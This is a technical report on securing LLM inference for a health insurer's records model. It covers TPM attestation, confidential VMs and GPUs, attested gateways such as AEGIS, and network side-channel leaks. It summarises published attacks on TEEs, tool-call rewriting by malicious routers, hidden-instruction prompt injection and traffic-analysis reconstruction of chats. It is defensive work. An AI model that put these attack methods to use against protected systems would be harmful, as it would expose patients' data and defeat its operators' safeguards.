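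A developer might accept a 15-second wait when logging in, but not for every prompt. Even the server's TPM could produce fewer than two quotes a second. It is more practical for the verifier to collect quotes in the background and for the gateway to look up the latest verdict, which takes about 33 milliseconds. The gateway can avoid most of that delay too by caching the verdict for a second or so.

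The TPM's speed limits how often the verifier can check. Nikou and colleagues collected new evidence every two seconds. At that rate, a TPM that takes 0.55 seconds per quote would be busy about a quarter of the time, and the desktop's TPM could not keep up.

Accounts differ on how much IMA slows the rest of the machine. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) reports that IMA caused no noticeable slowdown when compiling the Linux kernel, which opens many files, and that Keylime detected an unapproved script in under a second. But Red Hat warns that monitoring large numbers of files may significantly affect performance. IMA should slow a model server mostly at startup if the server opens a few very large files and then runs for weeks.

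### Updates change the expected values

If the insurer installs a kernel update and restarts its model servers, their boot measurements change, the verifier finds no match among its reference values, and the gateway drops every healthy server from the pool. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) explains that a verifier with only a list of approved hashes cannot distinguish an update from an attack. Ruffin and colleagues also saw such false alarms with Keylime after unexpected operating system updates.

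The usual remedy is to take updates only from the insurer's own copy of the software repository. Staff calculate the new hashes before releasing an update, and the verifier accepts both old and new values until every server has restarted. Staff must repeat this for each change to the firmware, kernel, drivers or gateway, which delays even urgent security patches. Until they delete the old values, an intruder can restart a server with the old, vulnerable version and still pass attestation. Anything locked to particular register values, such as a DevID key, also stops working after the update unless an administrator prepares for it.

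The 2021 paper proposes digitally signing updated files, so that the verifier can accept a new file from a trusted signer without knowing the file's hash in advance. This saves much of the work but makes the verifier rely on the signer. If the insurer's build system automatically signed every package it downloaded, it would have signed the malicious LiteLLM version 1.82.8.

### A quote describes the past

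An intruder can take over a server immediately after the server produces a quote. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this race condition is always possible and aim only to shorten the window. In the roadside system, the evidence was normally up to two seconds old, and the verifier tolerated gaps of up to ten seconds. If a model server received ten medical records a second, an intruder could read about 20 before the next quote, or 100 if the verifier waited the full ten seconds.

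More frequent quotes reduce this number but take more of the TPM's time. The gateway can also demand a fresh quote before an especially sensitive request, which adds a delay of half a second or more. When a server fails attestation, the gateway must close its existing connections to that server and open no new ones.

Nikou and colleagues argue that a system should report out-of-date evidence separately from evidence of tampering. Old evidence may only mean that the verifier is slow, so the gateway should hold requests and ask for evidence again. A failed measurement calls for an investigation.

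### Attacks in memory

Gedela and Yaswanth ran 500 scripted sessions with altered programs, edited logs, replayed reports and imitation TPMs, and their system detected all of them. They then attacked a running game by changing its memory with a debugger and by running code that existed only in memory. Both attacks succeeded because IMA measures files when they load and does not check memory afterwards. An intruder who exploited a flaw in the model-serving program to do the same would also leave every TPM register unchanged.

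IMA also depends on the kernel it runs in. *PDRIMA* (2025) notes that IMA's many extensions share this weakness. An intruder who controls the kernel can stop IMA from recording new files, although entries already in PCR 10 stay there until the next reboot.

Linux can restrict debuggers and changes to the running kernel. Gedela and Yaswanth expect this to help only partly, and the restrictions stop some maintenance tools from working. Regular restarts remove an intruder whose code exists only in memory, but each restart takes the server out of the pool while it reloads the model, and the intruder can return through the same flaw. A program that scans memory could catch more, but it needs extensive privileges and becomes a target itself. Hardware memory encryption, the subject of the next section, protects a virtual machine from its host but does not fix a flaw in the program running inside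 it.

### Model weights

Weights are data, and the model server usually loads them long after the boot measurements are complete. Someone who replaced the records model's weights could make it leave diagnoses out of its summaries, and the list of approved programs would still match. IMA can measure weights only if its policy covers them. In the 2019 cloud test, the policy covered executed files and files read by root, the administrator account. A well-run model server does not run as root, so that policy would have missed its weights. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* includes a sample policy that skips whole filesystems, so it would also miss weights stored on them.

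The insurer can add a rule for the directory that holds the weights and add their hashes to the reference values. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte a second adds 140 seconds to each start. Staff must also update the reference values whenever they change models.

A matching hash shows that the server read the approved file, but it does not show how the model behaves. The measurement also does not cover the copy that the server then loads into the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), which need their own attestation.

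## Attestation of model servers in trusted execution environments

A TPM signs a record of the software a machine has loaded, but it does not hide anything in the machine's memory. Suppose the insurer outgrows its own hardware and rents a server from a cloud company to run the records model. The cloud company's administrator controls the hypervisor and can read the memory of any ordinary virtual machine (VM) on it, including the medical records in the prompts, without changing any TPM register. In a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor encrypts memory with a key that neither the hypervisor nor the host's operating system holds, so the administrator should not be able to read it.

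### Confidential virtual machines

Intel's older technology, SGX (Software Guard Extensions), protects a single program. Intel TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich, 2025) found TDX considerably easier to use than SGX because it runs standard Linux and ordinary AI software. However, TDX requires trusting the VM's entire operating system and every service running there, rather than one program and a small supporting library as with SGX. TDX also does not encrypt the disk, so the customer has to do that separately.

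The encryption keeps out the host but not someone who can log in to the VM. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a root shell inside a confidential VM. Their system, EnclaveX, therefore gives decryption keys to the attested application rather than the whole VM, and disables memory dumps in the VM's kernel.

### A prompt's path to the GPU

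Large models usually run on a GPU, whose memory is outside the main processor's protected area. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU, but it works only with a TEE on the main processor. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, traced the encrypted links in such a server.

1. The gateway sends the prompt over TLS. The connection ends inside the confidential VM, where the model-serving program reads the prompt. The hypervisor sees only encrypted memory.
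2. The GPU cannot read the VM's protected memory. NVIDIA's driver therefore encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and copies the result to a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that both can reach.
3. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the link between the processor and its devices. It checks that nobody has altered the data and decrypts it.
4. The driver also encrypts the commands that start each calculation on the GPU.
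5. The new tokens return to the VM through a bounce buffer, and the VM sends the answer to the gateway over TLS.

How well a GPU protects data depends on its generation. Chrapek and colleagues note that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in one server. H100s in confidential mode therefore have to exchange data through the host, which makes them a poor choice for a model that needs several GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both GPU memory and NVLink traffic.

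### Checking the machine before releasing the key

The insurer can store the model's weights encrypted on the rented disk and keep the key on its own premises. The rented server gets the key only after the insurer's verifier has checked both the processor and the GPU. Schambach and colleagues describe these checks for a server with TDX and an NVIDIA GPU.

1. The confidential VM asks the TDX module, a protected part of Intel's firmware, for a report of its boot measurements.
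2. The VM passes the report to the quoting enclave, a separate protected program on the host. The quoting enclave signs it, which turns it into a quote.
3. The verifier follows the signature back to Intel's certificates and compares the measurements with the values the insurer has approved.
4. Software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce. The GPU returns a report that includes the nonce, signed with a key it derived at startup and certified with an identity key built into the chip.
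5. The verifier checks the GPU's certificates and asks NVIDIA's OCSP service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions in the report, downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions and compares every value.
7. If everything matches, the insurer's key server releases the key that decrypts the weights.

SEV-SNP works similarly, using AMD's certificates. EnclaveX adds a check before the last step. A module in the VM's kernel hashes the model-serving application and signs the hash, and the key server compares the hash with the insurer's policy. This detects an altered application inside an otherwise approved VM.

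The insurer calculates the reference values for its own VM, but NVIDIA supplies those for the GPU. A match in step 6 therefore shows that the GPU runs genuine NVIDIA firmware. The insurer still relies on NVIDIA for the quality of that firmware.

Schambach and colleagues timed 100 attestations of a TDX machine with one H200 GPU. The processor and GPU checks took 1.16 seconds on average, and the application check added about 0.015 seconds. A real deployment would probably take longer, because the test ran the verifier on the same host, with no network delay, and had Intel's certificates cached locally. The test also skipped one signature check, because the pre-production processor used a different Intel root key, and ignored some GPU measurements that the verifier did not recognise.

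Even a delay of several seconds would matter little if the server attests at startup and then runs for days. But the insurer cannot take the key back once the server has it. If an intruder gets into the VM an hour later, the weights are already in memory in usable form. The gateway can only stop sending prompts to that server and withhold the key when it next restarts.

### Tying the quote to the connection

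A dishonest administrator could run an approved confidential VM next to a program that copies prompts. The copying program could obtain a genuine attestation quote from the VM and present it to the gateway as its own. The gateway would then encrypt medical records to that program instead of the VM. Remote-attestation TLS (RA-TLS) addresses this by putting the server's TLS public key in the quote.

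1. The model server creates a TLS key pair inside its protected memory.
2. It requests a quote and supplies a hash of the public key. The signed quote includes that hash.
3. The server puts the quote into a certificate for the same public key.
4. During the TLS handshake, the gateway verifies the quote and checks that the hash inside it matches the certificate's public key.
5. The server signs the handshake with its private key, as in ordinary TLS.

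A program that copies the server's certificate cannot prove that it holds the matching private key, because that key exists only inside the confidential VM. TLS must therefore terminate inside the VM rather than at the cloud provider's load balancer. The gateway should also limit the age of the attestation quotes it accepts, since a server may create the certificate containing its quote long before a connection begins.

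Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that these protocols let an attacker divert a connection from the intended server to a compromised machine without the client noticing (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026). They tested seven ways of binding a quote to a connection, and none prevented the attack. The attack affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. One resulting vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, is rated high severity.

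The weakness arises because a quote identifies the software but not the server running it. A thousand machines can run the same approved VM, and an attacker may have broken the protection on one of them. The insurer can reduce this risk by also requiring a certificate issued by its own CA in the model server's name. An attacker would then need that certificate's private key as well as a machine that can produce a convincing quote.

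### What confidential mode costs

Measured reductions in a server's throughput (tokens produced per second) under confidential mode range from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on Google Cloud. The table shows their results and those of the other groups as a share of the throughput without confidential mode.

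| Study | Hardware | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD processor | Llama 2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Intel TDX | Llama 3.1 8B, batches of 1 to 64 | About 26–39% |
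| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Intel TDX, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, Intel TDX, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Intel TDX, tuned | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |

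Some of these figures differ from the published ones. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, dividing the difference by the lower, confidential throughput. Schambach and colleagues report 35.0% to 62.8% and probably did the same, because the delay between tokens in that test rose by only 35.2% to 73.9%. If throughput had fallen by 62.8%, the delay would have more than doubled.

### Why the measurements disagree

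Asad and Grunseid traced much of the slowdown in confidential mode to the commands the server sends to the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.45 microseconds without it. In one test with eight requests at once, the server sent about 185 commands in each step that generated a new set of tokens. This added about 2.3 milliseconds to a step that took 4.5 milliseconds without confidential mode, and throughput fell by a third. If a larger batch made the ordinary step last 22 milliseconds, the same delay would reduce throughput by only about 9%.

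The server can also record many commands as one sequence, called a CUDA graph, and send them together. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long when the server sent the commands separately, but only 4% longer when it used a CUDA graph.

The 34–39% loss had a related cause. SGLang, a model-serving program, normally copies finished tokens to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones. In confidential mode, the GPU had to wait for each copy. A patch moved the copying to a separate thread and removed nearly all of the loss, although the table's before and after figures come from different models. The patch was not yet standard in the released software, so the insurer should check for it before buying extra GPUs.

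When a model runs on several GPUs, the GPUs also have to encrypt the data they send each other. This encryption reduces throughput most when the input is long and the output is short, as when the records model summarizes a hospital file in a few paragraphs. Asad and Grunseid tested 32,000 input tokens with 256 output tokens. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.5% of its throughput when the GPUs split the attention calculation and exchanged results at every layer. Qwen3.5-397B lost only 1.9% in a setup that avoided this exchange.

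These explanations do not account for everything in the table. Chrapek et al. and Wang et al. both used a single H100 but chose different processors, models and loads, and Wang et al. did not investigate where the time was spent. The H100 also encrypts less than the B200, so equal performance losses would not mean equal protection. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured speed and assumed the security was sound. Intel supported the ETH Zurich study and lent hardware for it.

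An average loss may also not reflect how a server behaves under heavy load. In a second test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-30B-A3B in confidential mode peaked at 0.84 requests a second with 32 simultaneous requests. Without confidential mode, throughput kept rising until 40 simultaneous requests, where it reached 1.01 requests a second. At 32, the typical wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it, because only the confidential server was full. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15–25% more capacity and then testing with real traffic.

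For a small model with few users, the insurer may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 7B on an Intel processor with TDX and found that a confidential GPU could cost up to twice as much per token when batches were small. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or sooner with longer inputs. Hospital reports are often long, so the insurer would have to test its own workload.

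### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers broke the protection of all three processor technologies with interposers, small devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. Keysight (2025) describes the first two attacks, WireTap from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Their interposers cost between $50 and $1,000 and defeated confidentiality and attestation on servers with DDR4 memory. The third attack, TEE.fail, also worked on servers with the newer DDR5 memory.

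| Attack | Technologies | Access needed | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | SGX with DDR4 | Physical access | Confidentiality and attestation |
| Battering RAM (2025) | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical access | Confidentiality and attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the host's software | Confidentiality on all three, and attestation on Intel |
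| DDRop (2026) | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Brief physical access and control of the host's software | Protection against outdated memory on all three, and confidentiality and attestation on TDX |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most for GPU servers. The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own status check rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an attacker can sign a false quote for any software. The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation with evidence from a GPU in a different computer while their own workload ran with no TEE protection. One of the programs they broke this way was a front end for a language model. The insurer's verifier would have accepted such a server and released the weights key to it.

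De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) followed in September with *DDRop*, an attack using a device whose parts they price at $159. The attacker needs one short visit to the server and then works entirely through software. The attack exploits the lack of a freshness guarantee, which means the processor cannot distinguish current encrypted memory from an old copy.

Researchers used the DDRop attack on Intel TDX to read a running VM's memory and to give a rogue VM the measurement of a trusted one. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that they demonstrated the memory reads only in TDX's default mode. TDX's stronger optional mode would not stop the false measurement, so an attacker could still start a VM that copies prompts, pass the gateway's check and receive newly sent medical records.

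Intel and AMD do not promise protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research does not change this position, and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded to DDRop in the same way and that a simple software patch is not feasible. Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to Intel's move from SGX for personal computers, which had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, to the server version, which gave up some of that strength to protect up to a terabyte. Intel told them that it cannot fix this by updating existing processors.

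The insurer's practical protection is therefore to control who has physical access to the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that attackers could gain access through data-centre employees, tampering during delivery or government compulsion. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the hardware is in a secure data centre, or accepting only listed processors whose location the customer knows. Both measures make the insurer rely on the cloud company's physical security, so they offer less than the usual promise of protection from the cloud company itself.

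### Attacks from the host's software

Other attacks need no physical access, so an administrator could carry them out remotely. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, which gave a malicious host full access to the memory of VMs protected by SEV-SNP and let it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time. AMD responded with firmware updates.

Researchers at the German security institute CISPA found another flaw in AMD's Zen 1 through Zen 5 processors. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) describes it as a threat to the integrity of confidential VMs that does not require reading their memory. AMD rated it low severity and told SecurityWeek that server patches had been available since July 2025.

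Two more attacks on SEV-SNP, Mior and Skyfall, require control of the hypervisor, and Mior also requires control of the BIOS, the server's startup firmware. According to The Hacker News (2026), AMD dated its first fixes 12 August 2026 but planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior. A customer who rents the server has to wait for the cloud company to install this firmware.

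Attestation helps with flaws that have a patch. The quote includes the version of the processor's security firmware, so the insurer's verifier can reject a server that has not installed the fix. This check would not have helped against TEE.fail, where the machines were fully updated.

A host can also learn something from a VM without reading the contents of its memory. TDXRay, a research tool, traces which parts of memory a TDX machine uses and when. In a document titled *TDXRay*, AMD treats such tracing as a known limitation outside the protection SEV-SNP promises, and recommends that developers write code whose timing does not depend on secret data.

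### What a customer can verify

How much a customer can verify depends on who builds the software in the confidential VM. If the insurer rents a confidential GPU server, it builds the VM itself, knows which measurements to expect and can run its own verifier. Chrapek and colleagues rented such a server from Azure, and Wang and colleagues rented one from Google Cloud. The customer still has to trust the chip makers and whoever controls physical access to the server.

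With a finished model service, the service company builds the VM. Before sending a medical record, the insurer's gateway would need:

- a recent quote and GPU report that the gateway can check itself, rather than a statement on a website that somebody else has checked them
- a TLS key bound to the quote, with the connection ending inside the attested VM
- published code from which an outsider can reproduce the measurement
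- a hash of the weights in the attested evidence, if the insurer needs to know which model answered

If the company does not publish its code, the gateway can confirm only that the program running is the one whose hash the company announced. The insurer would not know whether that program stores prompts.

An ordinary API connection, such as the one the insurer uses for letters, provides none of this evidence. The server's certificate covers only the provider's domain name, while client certificates and workload identity federation identify the customer, not the provider's software.

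### Approved code can still fail

A TEE protects whatever program the insurer has approved, even if its settings send every prompt to an outside monitoring service. The measurements therefore have to cover the configuration as well as the code.

An intruder who exploits a flaw in the approved program can read the prompts in the protected memory. The encryption may also make the intruder harder to find, because security tools on the host cannot read the VM's memory.

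Attestation also does not test the model's behavior. The quote and GPU report will be the same whether the records model answers correctly, gives a wrong summary or follows instructions hidden in a claimant's document.

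## Gateways whose code the client can verify

Mutual TLS proves to the claims service that it has reached the gateway, but the gateway's operator can still read and rewrite everything that passes through it. This matters most if the insurer rents its gateway from another company, but a dishonest administrator on the insurer's own staff could do the same.

The claims service can use attestation to check which program is running. But if the whole gateway ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the measurement would cover a large program that changes often, and Xie and colleagues argue that no client could check that much code. Two designs from 2026 therefore run only the part that handles plaintext in an enclave, a TEE for one small program. User accounts, quotas and billing records stay on an ordinary host, which the client does not have to trust with its prompts.

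Both prototypes use AWS Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines with no disk or network connection of their own. All traffic passes through the host, but only as ciphertext.

### How AEGIS handles a prompt

In AEGIS, a design by Xie and colleagues, the client runs a small local proxy, called the sidecar, that already has the measurement of an enclave the client has approved.

1. The sidecar sends the enclave a nonce. The enclave returns a quote with the nonce, its measurement and a hash of its TLS certificate.
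2. The sidecar checks the signature and all three values, and confirms that debugging is off.
3. If every check succeeds, the sidecar sends the prompt and the client's gateway key over a connection that accepts only that certificate. Otherwise it sends nothing.
4. The enclave passes the gateway key to the host. The host checks the account and returns a provider key and the name of a destination.
5. The enclave looks up the name in a table inside its own measured code and refuses the request if the name is missing.
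6. The enclave replaces the gateway key with the provider key and forwards the prompt unchanged over TLS.
7. The enclave relays the response as it arrives and reports only token counts, status and timing to the host.

In some earlier attested gateways, the client verifies a signature after the response arrives, when it has already sent the prompt. A late check is also risky for a coding agent, which may run a command from the beginning of a response before the signature arrives at the end. In AEGIS, the whole response comes through a connection that the sidecar has already checked.

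The channel between enclave and host has 18 fields in two kinds of message, and none can hold a network address or any part of a prompt. The host can still choose any destination in the table. If the insurer's table contained both the records model and the provider, a dishonest operator could send a medical record to the provider without breaking any rule that the enclave enforces. Even if the provider rejected the request because it does not offer the named model, it would already have the record. To prevent this, the insurer would need a separate enclave image for medical records, with only the records model in its table.

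AEGIS also leaves the provider keys on the host, so an attacker who exploited a flaw like those in LiteLLM could still steal the keys but could not read the prompts. In exchange, the insurer loses some of a gateway's usual functions. The enclave does not translate between providers' formats, so each application has to use the format of the provider it calls. The host cannot filter prompts by content because it never sees them.

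### Attacks on AEGIS

Xie and colleagues tested an ordinary gateway and AEGIS against the four attacks from Liu and colleagues' router study. The first attack rewrote a tool call, the second did so only after a trigger, the third replaced a software package with a malicious one of a similar name, and the fourth searched the traffic for secrets. All four succeeded on the ordinary gateway and failed on AEGIS.

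They also made the host name an unknown destination, and the enclave refused the request. When a server answered with a redirect to an attacker's address, the enclave passed the redirect to the client without following it. If a provider account fails, the enclave may try another, but only until the client has received the first bytes of a response. This prevents the client from receiving parts of two different answers.

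These tests show that the host lacks the access it would need for the attacks. They provide little evidence about attacks on the enclave itself, and Xie and colleagues excluded those that rely on physical access or processor flaws.

A proof makes the assumptions explicit. Suppose the host knows that the client sent one of two prompts, which look the same in length, timing and everything else visible from outside, and has to guess which. Its advantage over a coin toss is at most the sum of five terms:

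`memory isolation + correct execution + attestation + client channel + provider channel`

Each term is the attacker's chance of breaking that part of the system. All five are negligible if the hardware and encryption work as intended, but the attestation term would be large if an attacker could forge quotes, as TEE.fail made possible on Intel processors. The proof also assumes that the program in the enclave leaks nothing by itself. Xie and colleagues support that assumption with tests and code review, and leave a machine-checked proof to future work.

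### From source code to measurement

A matching measurement is useful only if somebody has read the code behind it. AEGIS therefore has a reproducible build, which means anyone who compiles the published source with the published instructions gets an identical image and so the same measurement. The client, or an auditor it trusts, reads the source, builds it and gives the resulting measurement to the sidecar.

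The operator must also sign each release and enter it in a transparency log, a public list designed to expose any later change or deletion. The sidecar checks that the release is in the log and that the log still contains everything it held at the last check. Without these checks, the operator could give the insurer a build that no other customer sees. A log could still show different contents to different clients, so outside monitors have to compare the copies they receive.

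The relay is 851 lines long. By a broader count, it has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for OpenGradient's TEE Gateway, which translates requests and handles payments inside its enclave. The relay's enclave also contains a networking toolkit and a base image, which have to be correct too but are not included in the 851 lines. Xie and colleagues expect the wider community to audit these once for everyone.

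To test whether ordinary users could review the relay, the researchers planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten, and Codex found eight. Codex missed a mismatch between a destination's host name and path, and a change that let the host control the model name in the prompt. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean code.

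This is encouraging for 851 lines, but ten faults are a small sample, and a malicious author would probably hide a fault more carefully. One of the two missed faults was in the code that sets the destination, which determines who receives a medical record. An insurer should have a person review the code as well.

### What AEGIS costs

To measure the relay's own delay, Xie and colleagues replaced the provider with a local server that answered immediately.

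| Measurement | Added time |
|---|---|
| Small request through AEGIS | 5.7 ms |
| Small request through the same relay without an enclave | 3.7 ms |
| 1 MB request through AEGIS | 52 ms |
| 4 MB request through AEGIS | 183 ms |
| Opening an attested session, once | 12 ms |

The enclave and sidecar therefore account for about 2 milliseconds of the delay on a small request. Large requests take longer because the system encrypts every byte and copies it across the extra hops, so a scanned hospital report would take longer than a typed one.

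All 300 test requests to real providers succeeded, and the median response took between 0.9 and 1.2 seconds. In a separate comparison with direct calls to a provider, AEGIS added a median of 19.5 milliseconds before the first token, a delay too short for a claims handler to notice.

### Contracts for routes, fallbacks and prices

AEGIS guarantees that a prompt goes only to a listed destination. Wang and Tian address a narrower question, which is whether the gateway was allowed to use that destination for this request and at this point. Their enclave program chooses the route, builds the provider's request and calculates the charge. Before it does so, the client sends it a contract with five parts:

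- the permitted routes, each with a provider, a model, an account and an address
- the routes where the request may start
- the permitted fallbacks, each with the kinds of failure that allow it
- the maximum number of attempts
- a hash of the price list the client has accepted

The operator signs a policy in the same format, and the enclave permits only what both documents allow. In the example below, A is the insurer's records model, B is a standby copy in another data centre, and P is the provider's model.

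| Part | Claims service's contract | Operator's policy | What applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | A, B | A, B, P | A, B |
| Starting routes | A | A, B, P | A |
| Fallbacks | A to B after a timeout or overload | A to B or P after a timeout | A to B after a timeout |
| Attempts | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Price list | March | March | March |

The enclave would reject the request if the price lists differed or if the two documents had no starting route in common. The operator can narrow what the client permits but cannot widen it. If an administrator carelessly added the provider's model as a fallback, the change would affect only the operator's column, so the medical record would stay inside the company.

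Wang and Tian work through the rule "start at A, and use B only after a retriable failure at A". A retriable failure is one that may be temporary, such as a timeout.

| What happened | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeded | Accept | The request may start at A |
| A timed out, then B succeeded | Accept | A timeout permits the fallback |
| B succeeded without an attempt at A | Reject | The request may not start at B |
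| A failed permanently, then B succeeded | Reject | This failure does not permit the fallback |
| A timed out, then B's model answered at another address | Reject | The contract also fixes B's address |

A plain list of permitted destinations would have accepted the first four cases, because they involve only A and B.

### The signed record

At the end of a response, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the token counts, the charge and a hash of the complete answer. The client recomputes the permitted routes from its own copy of the contract, hashes the text it received and compares both with the record. In one test, Wang and Tian removed the failed attempt at A from a record, leaving only the successful one at B. The client's software rejected the record, but the answer had already arrived.

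The client can display text as it comes in, but it should wait for a valid record before doing anything irreversible, such as paying a claim. A dishonest operator can withhold the record, which leaves the client with an unconfirmed answer.

The client can also recalculate the charge:

`charge = (uncached input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate) / 1,000,000`

Suppose a letter uses 6,000 input tokens, 2,000 of them cached by the provider, and 500 output tokens. At hypothetical rates per million tokens of $2 for uncached input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output, the charge is (8,000 + 400 + 5,000) / 1,000,000, or $0.0134. If the gateway company billed more, its bill would contradict the record signed by its own enclave. However, the token counts come from the provider, so the client cannot use the record to detect a provider's miscount. AEGIS has no equivalent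 protection, because its host keeps the usage records and can change them.

Wang and Tian also keep provider keys away from the host. A key's owner checks the enclave's quote, then encrypts the key so that only that enclave can decrypt it. The enclave holds the key in memory and loses it on every restart, so the insurer would need a system that can check a new enclave and upload the keys again at any hour.

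### What Wang and Tian measured

The contract system added 0.442 milliseconds to the 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish. Wang and Tian compared it with an ordinary gateway in 30 trials of 1,000 requests each and calculated the difference within each trial. With 32 requests at once, the 95th-percentile latency was 4.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.7 for the ordinary gateway. Peak throughput fell by about a fifth, from 13,500 to 10,650 requests a second.

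All of this ran on one Apple computer without an enclave, so the figures include encryption, contract checks and signatures but not the overhead of isolation. They are not directly comparable to the 5.7 milliseconds for AEGIS, which include an enclave and the transfer to and from it.

In the test with a real provider on Nitro Enclaves, all 30 requests completed and the client accepted every record. This shows that the parts work together, but little more. A system that failed one request in ten would still complete 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Each contract contained only one route, so no live request used a fallback, the main feature of the design. Wang and Tian tested fallbacks only with simulated providers, in seven scenarios.

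Wang and Tian's enclave also does more than the AEGIS relay, because it interprets contracts and rewrites requests into each provider's format. Xie and colleagues object to designs of this kind because, if attested code changes the content, a quote shows that the code ran but not that the provider received exactly what the client wrote. Wang and Tian partly address this by having the client recalculate the initial provider request and compare its hash with the record. The client still has to trust that the published rewriting rules are correct.

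### Where to keep the rules

AEGIS fixes its destinations in the image, while Wang and Tian's system receives them with each request. *MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) takes an approach between the two. It describes a system that stores facts about users and their work for several AI agents to share. The system is not a gateway, but it must decide which agent may read what. It runs the policy engine Open Policy Agent inside a TEE and includes a hash of the policy files in the measurement. If a cloud administrator edits a rule, the measurement changes and clients refuse to connect.

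| Place for the rules | Example | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| In the program image | AEGIS's destinations | A new build, a new audit of the change and a new measurement for every client |
| In files covered by the measurement | MemTrust's access policy | A new measurement for every client, with the program unchanged |
| In signed documents sent with the request | Wang and Tian's contracts | A new signature from the operator or a new contract from the client |

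Fixing a rule more firmly in the measurement makes it harder to change secretly, but also makes legitimate changes more work. If MemTrust's policy listed individual employees, the measurement would change whenever someone joined or left. Contracts avoid this, but they rely on the claims service to send the right one. An intruder who controlled the claims service could write a contract that allowed the provider's model to be used on medical records, and only the operator's policy could then prevent it.

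The insurer can divide its rules by how often they change. The ban on sending medical records to the provider should be permanent, so it belongs in the image that handles those records. Prices, models and fallbacks for letters change often, so they are better suited to contracts.

### What size and timing reveal

The enclave hides what a prompt says but not how long it is or when it arrives. TLS adds a fixed amount to the size of each message, so an observer can work out the original size. This reveals more with language models than with most software, because a model usually streams its answer in small pieces and the observer can work out the size of each one.

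In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether someone watching the network could tell what a conversation was about. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses. For 17 of the models, they projected that an observer could identify 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations without a false alarm, even if only one in 10,000 conversations was about that subject.

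The projection goes beyond the data. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions could have a true error rate of one in 4,000. Because the subject is so rare, most of its alerts would be false at that rate. The basic finding is much firmer, since the classifiers did better than chance on every model.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover the conversation itself. Their attacker uses the same application as the victim and collects a library of conversations with their traffic patterns. The attacker then finds the patterns most similar to the victim's, has a language model write text that fits the observed sizes, and refines the result in several rounds. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered about 70% of the information on average.

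That figure combines similarity of characters, phrases and meaning, and an attempt counts as successful if the reconstructed text is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original. A reconstruction could therefore get a patient's name wrong but still identify the illness, which alone would be a serious leak for the insurer.

Padding messages to standard sizes, grouping tokens and inserting dummy packets all make these attacks harder, but McDonald and Bar Or found that none of them removed the leak. Zhang and colleagues found full defences in only one of seven common types of deployment. A gateway can also undo any padding the provider added, as the AEGIS enclave does when it repackages each response for the client.

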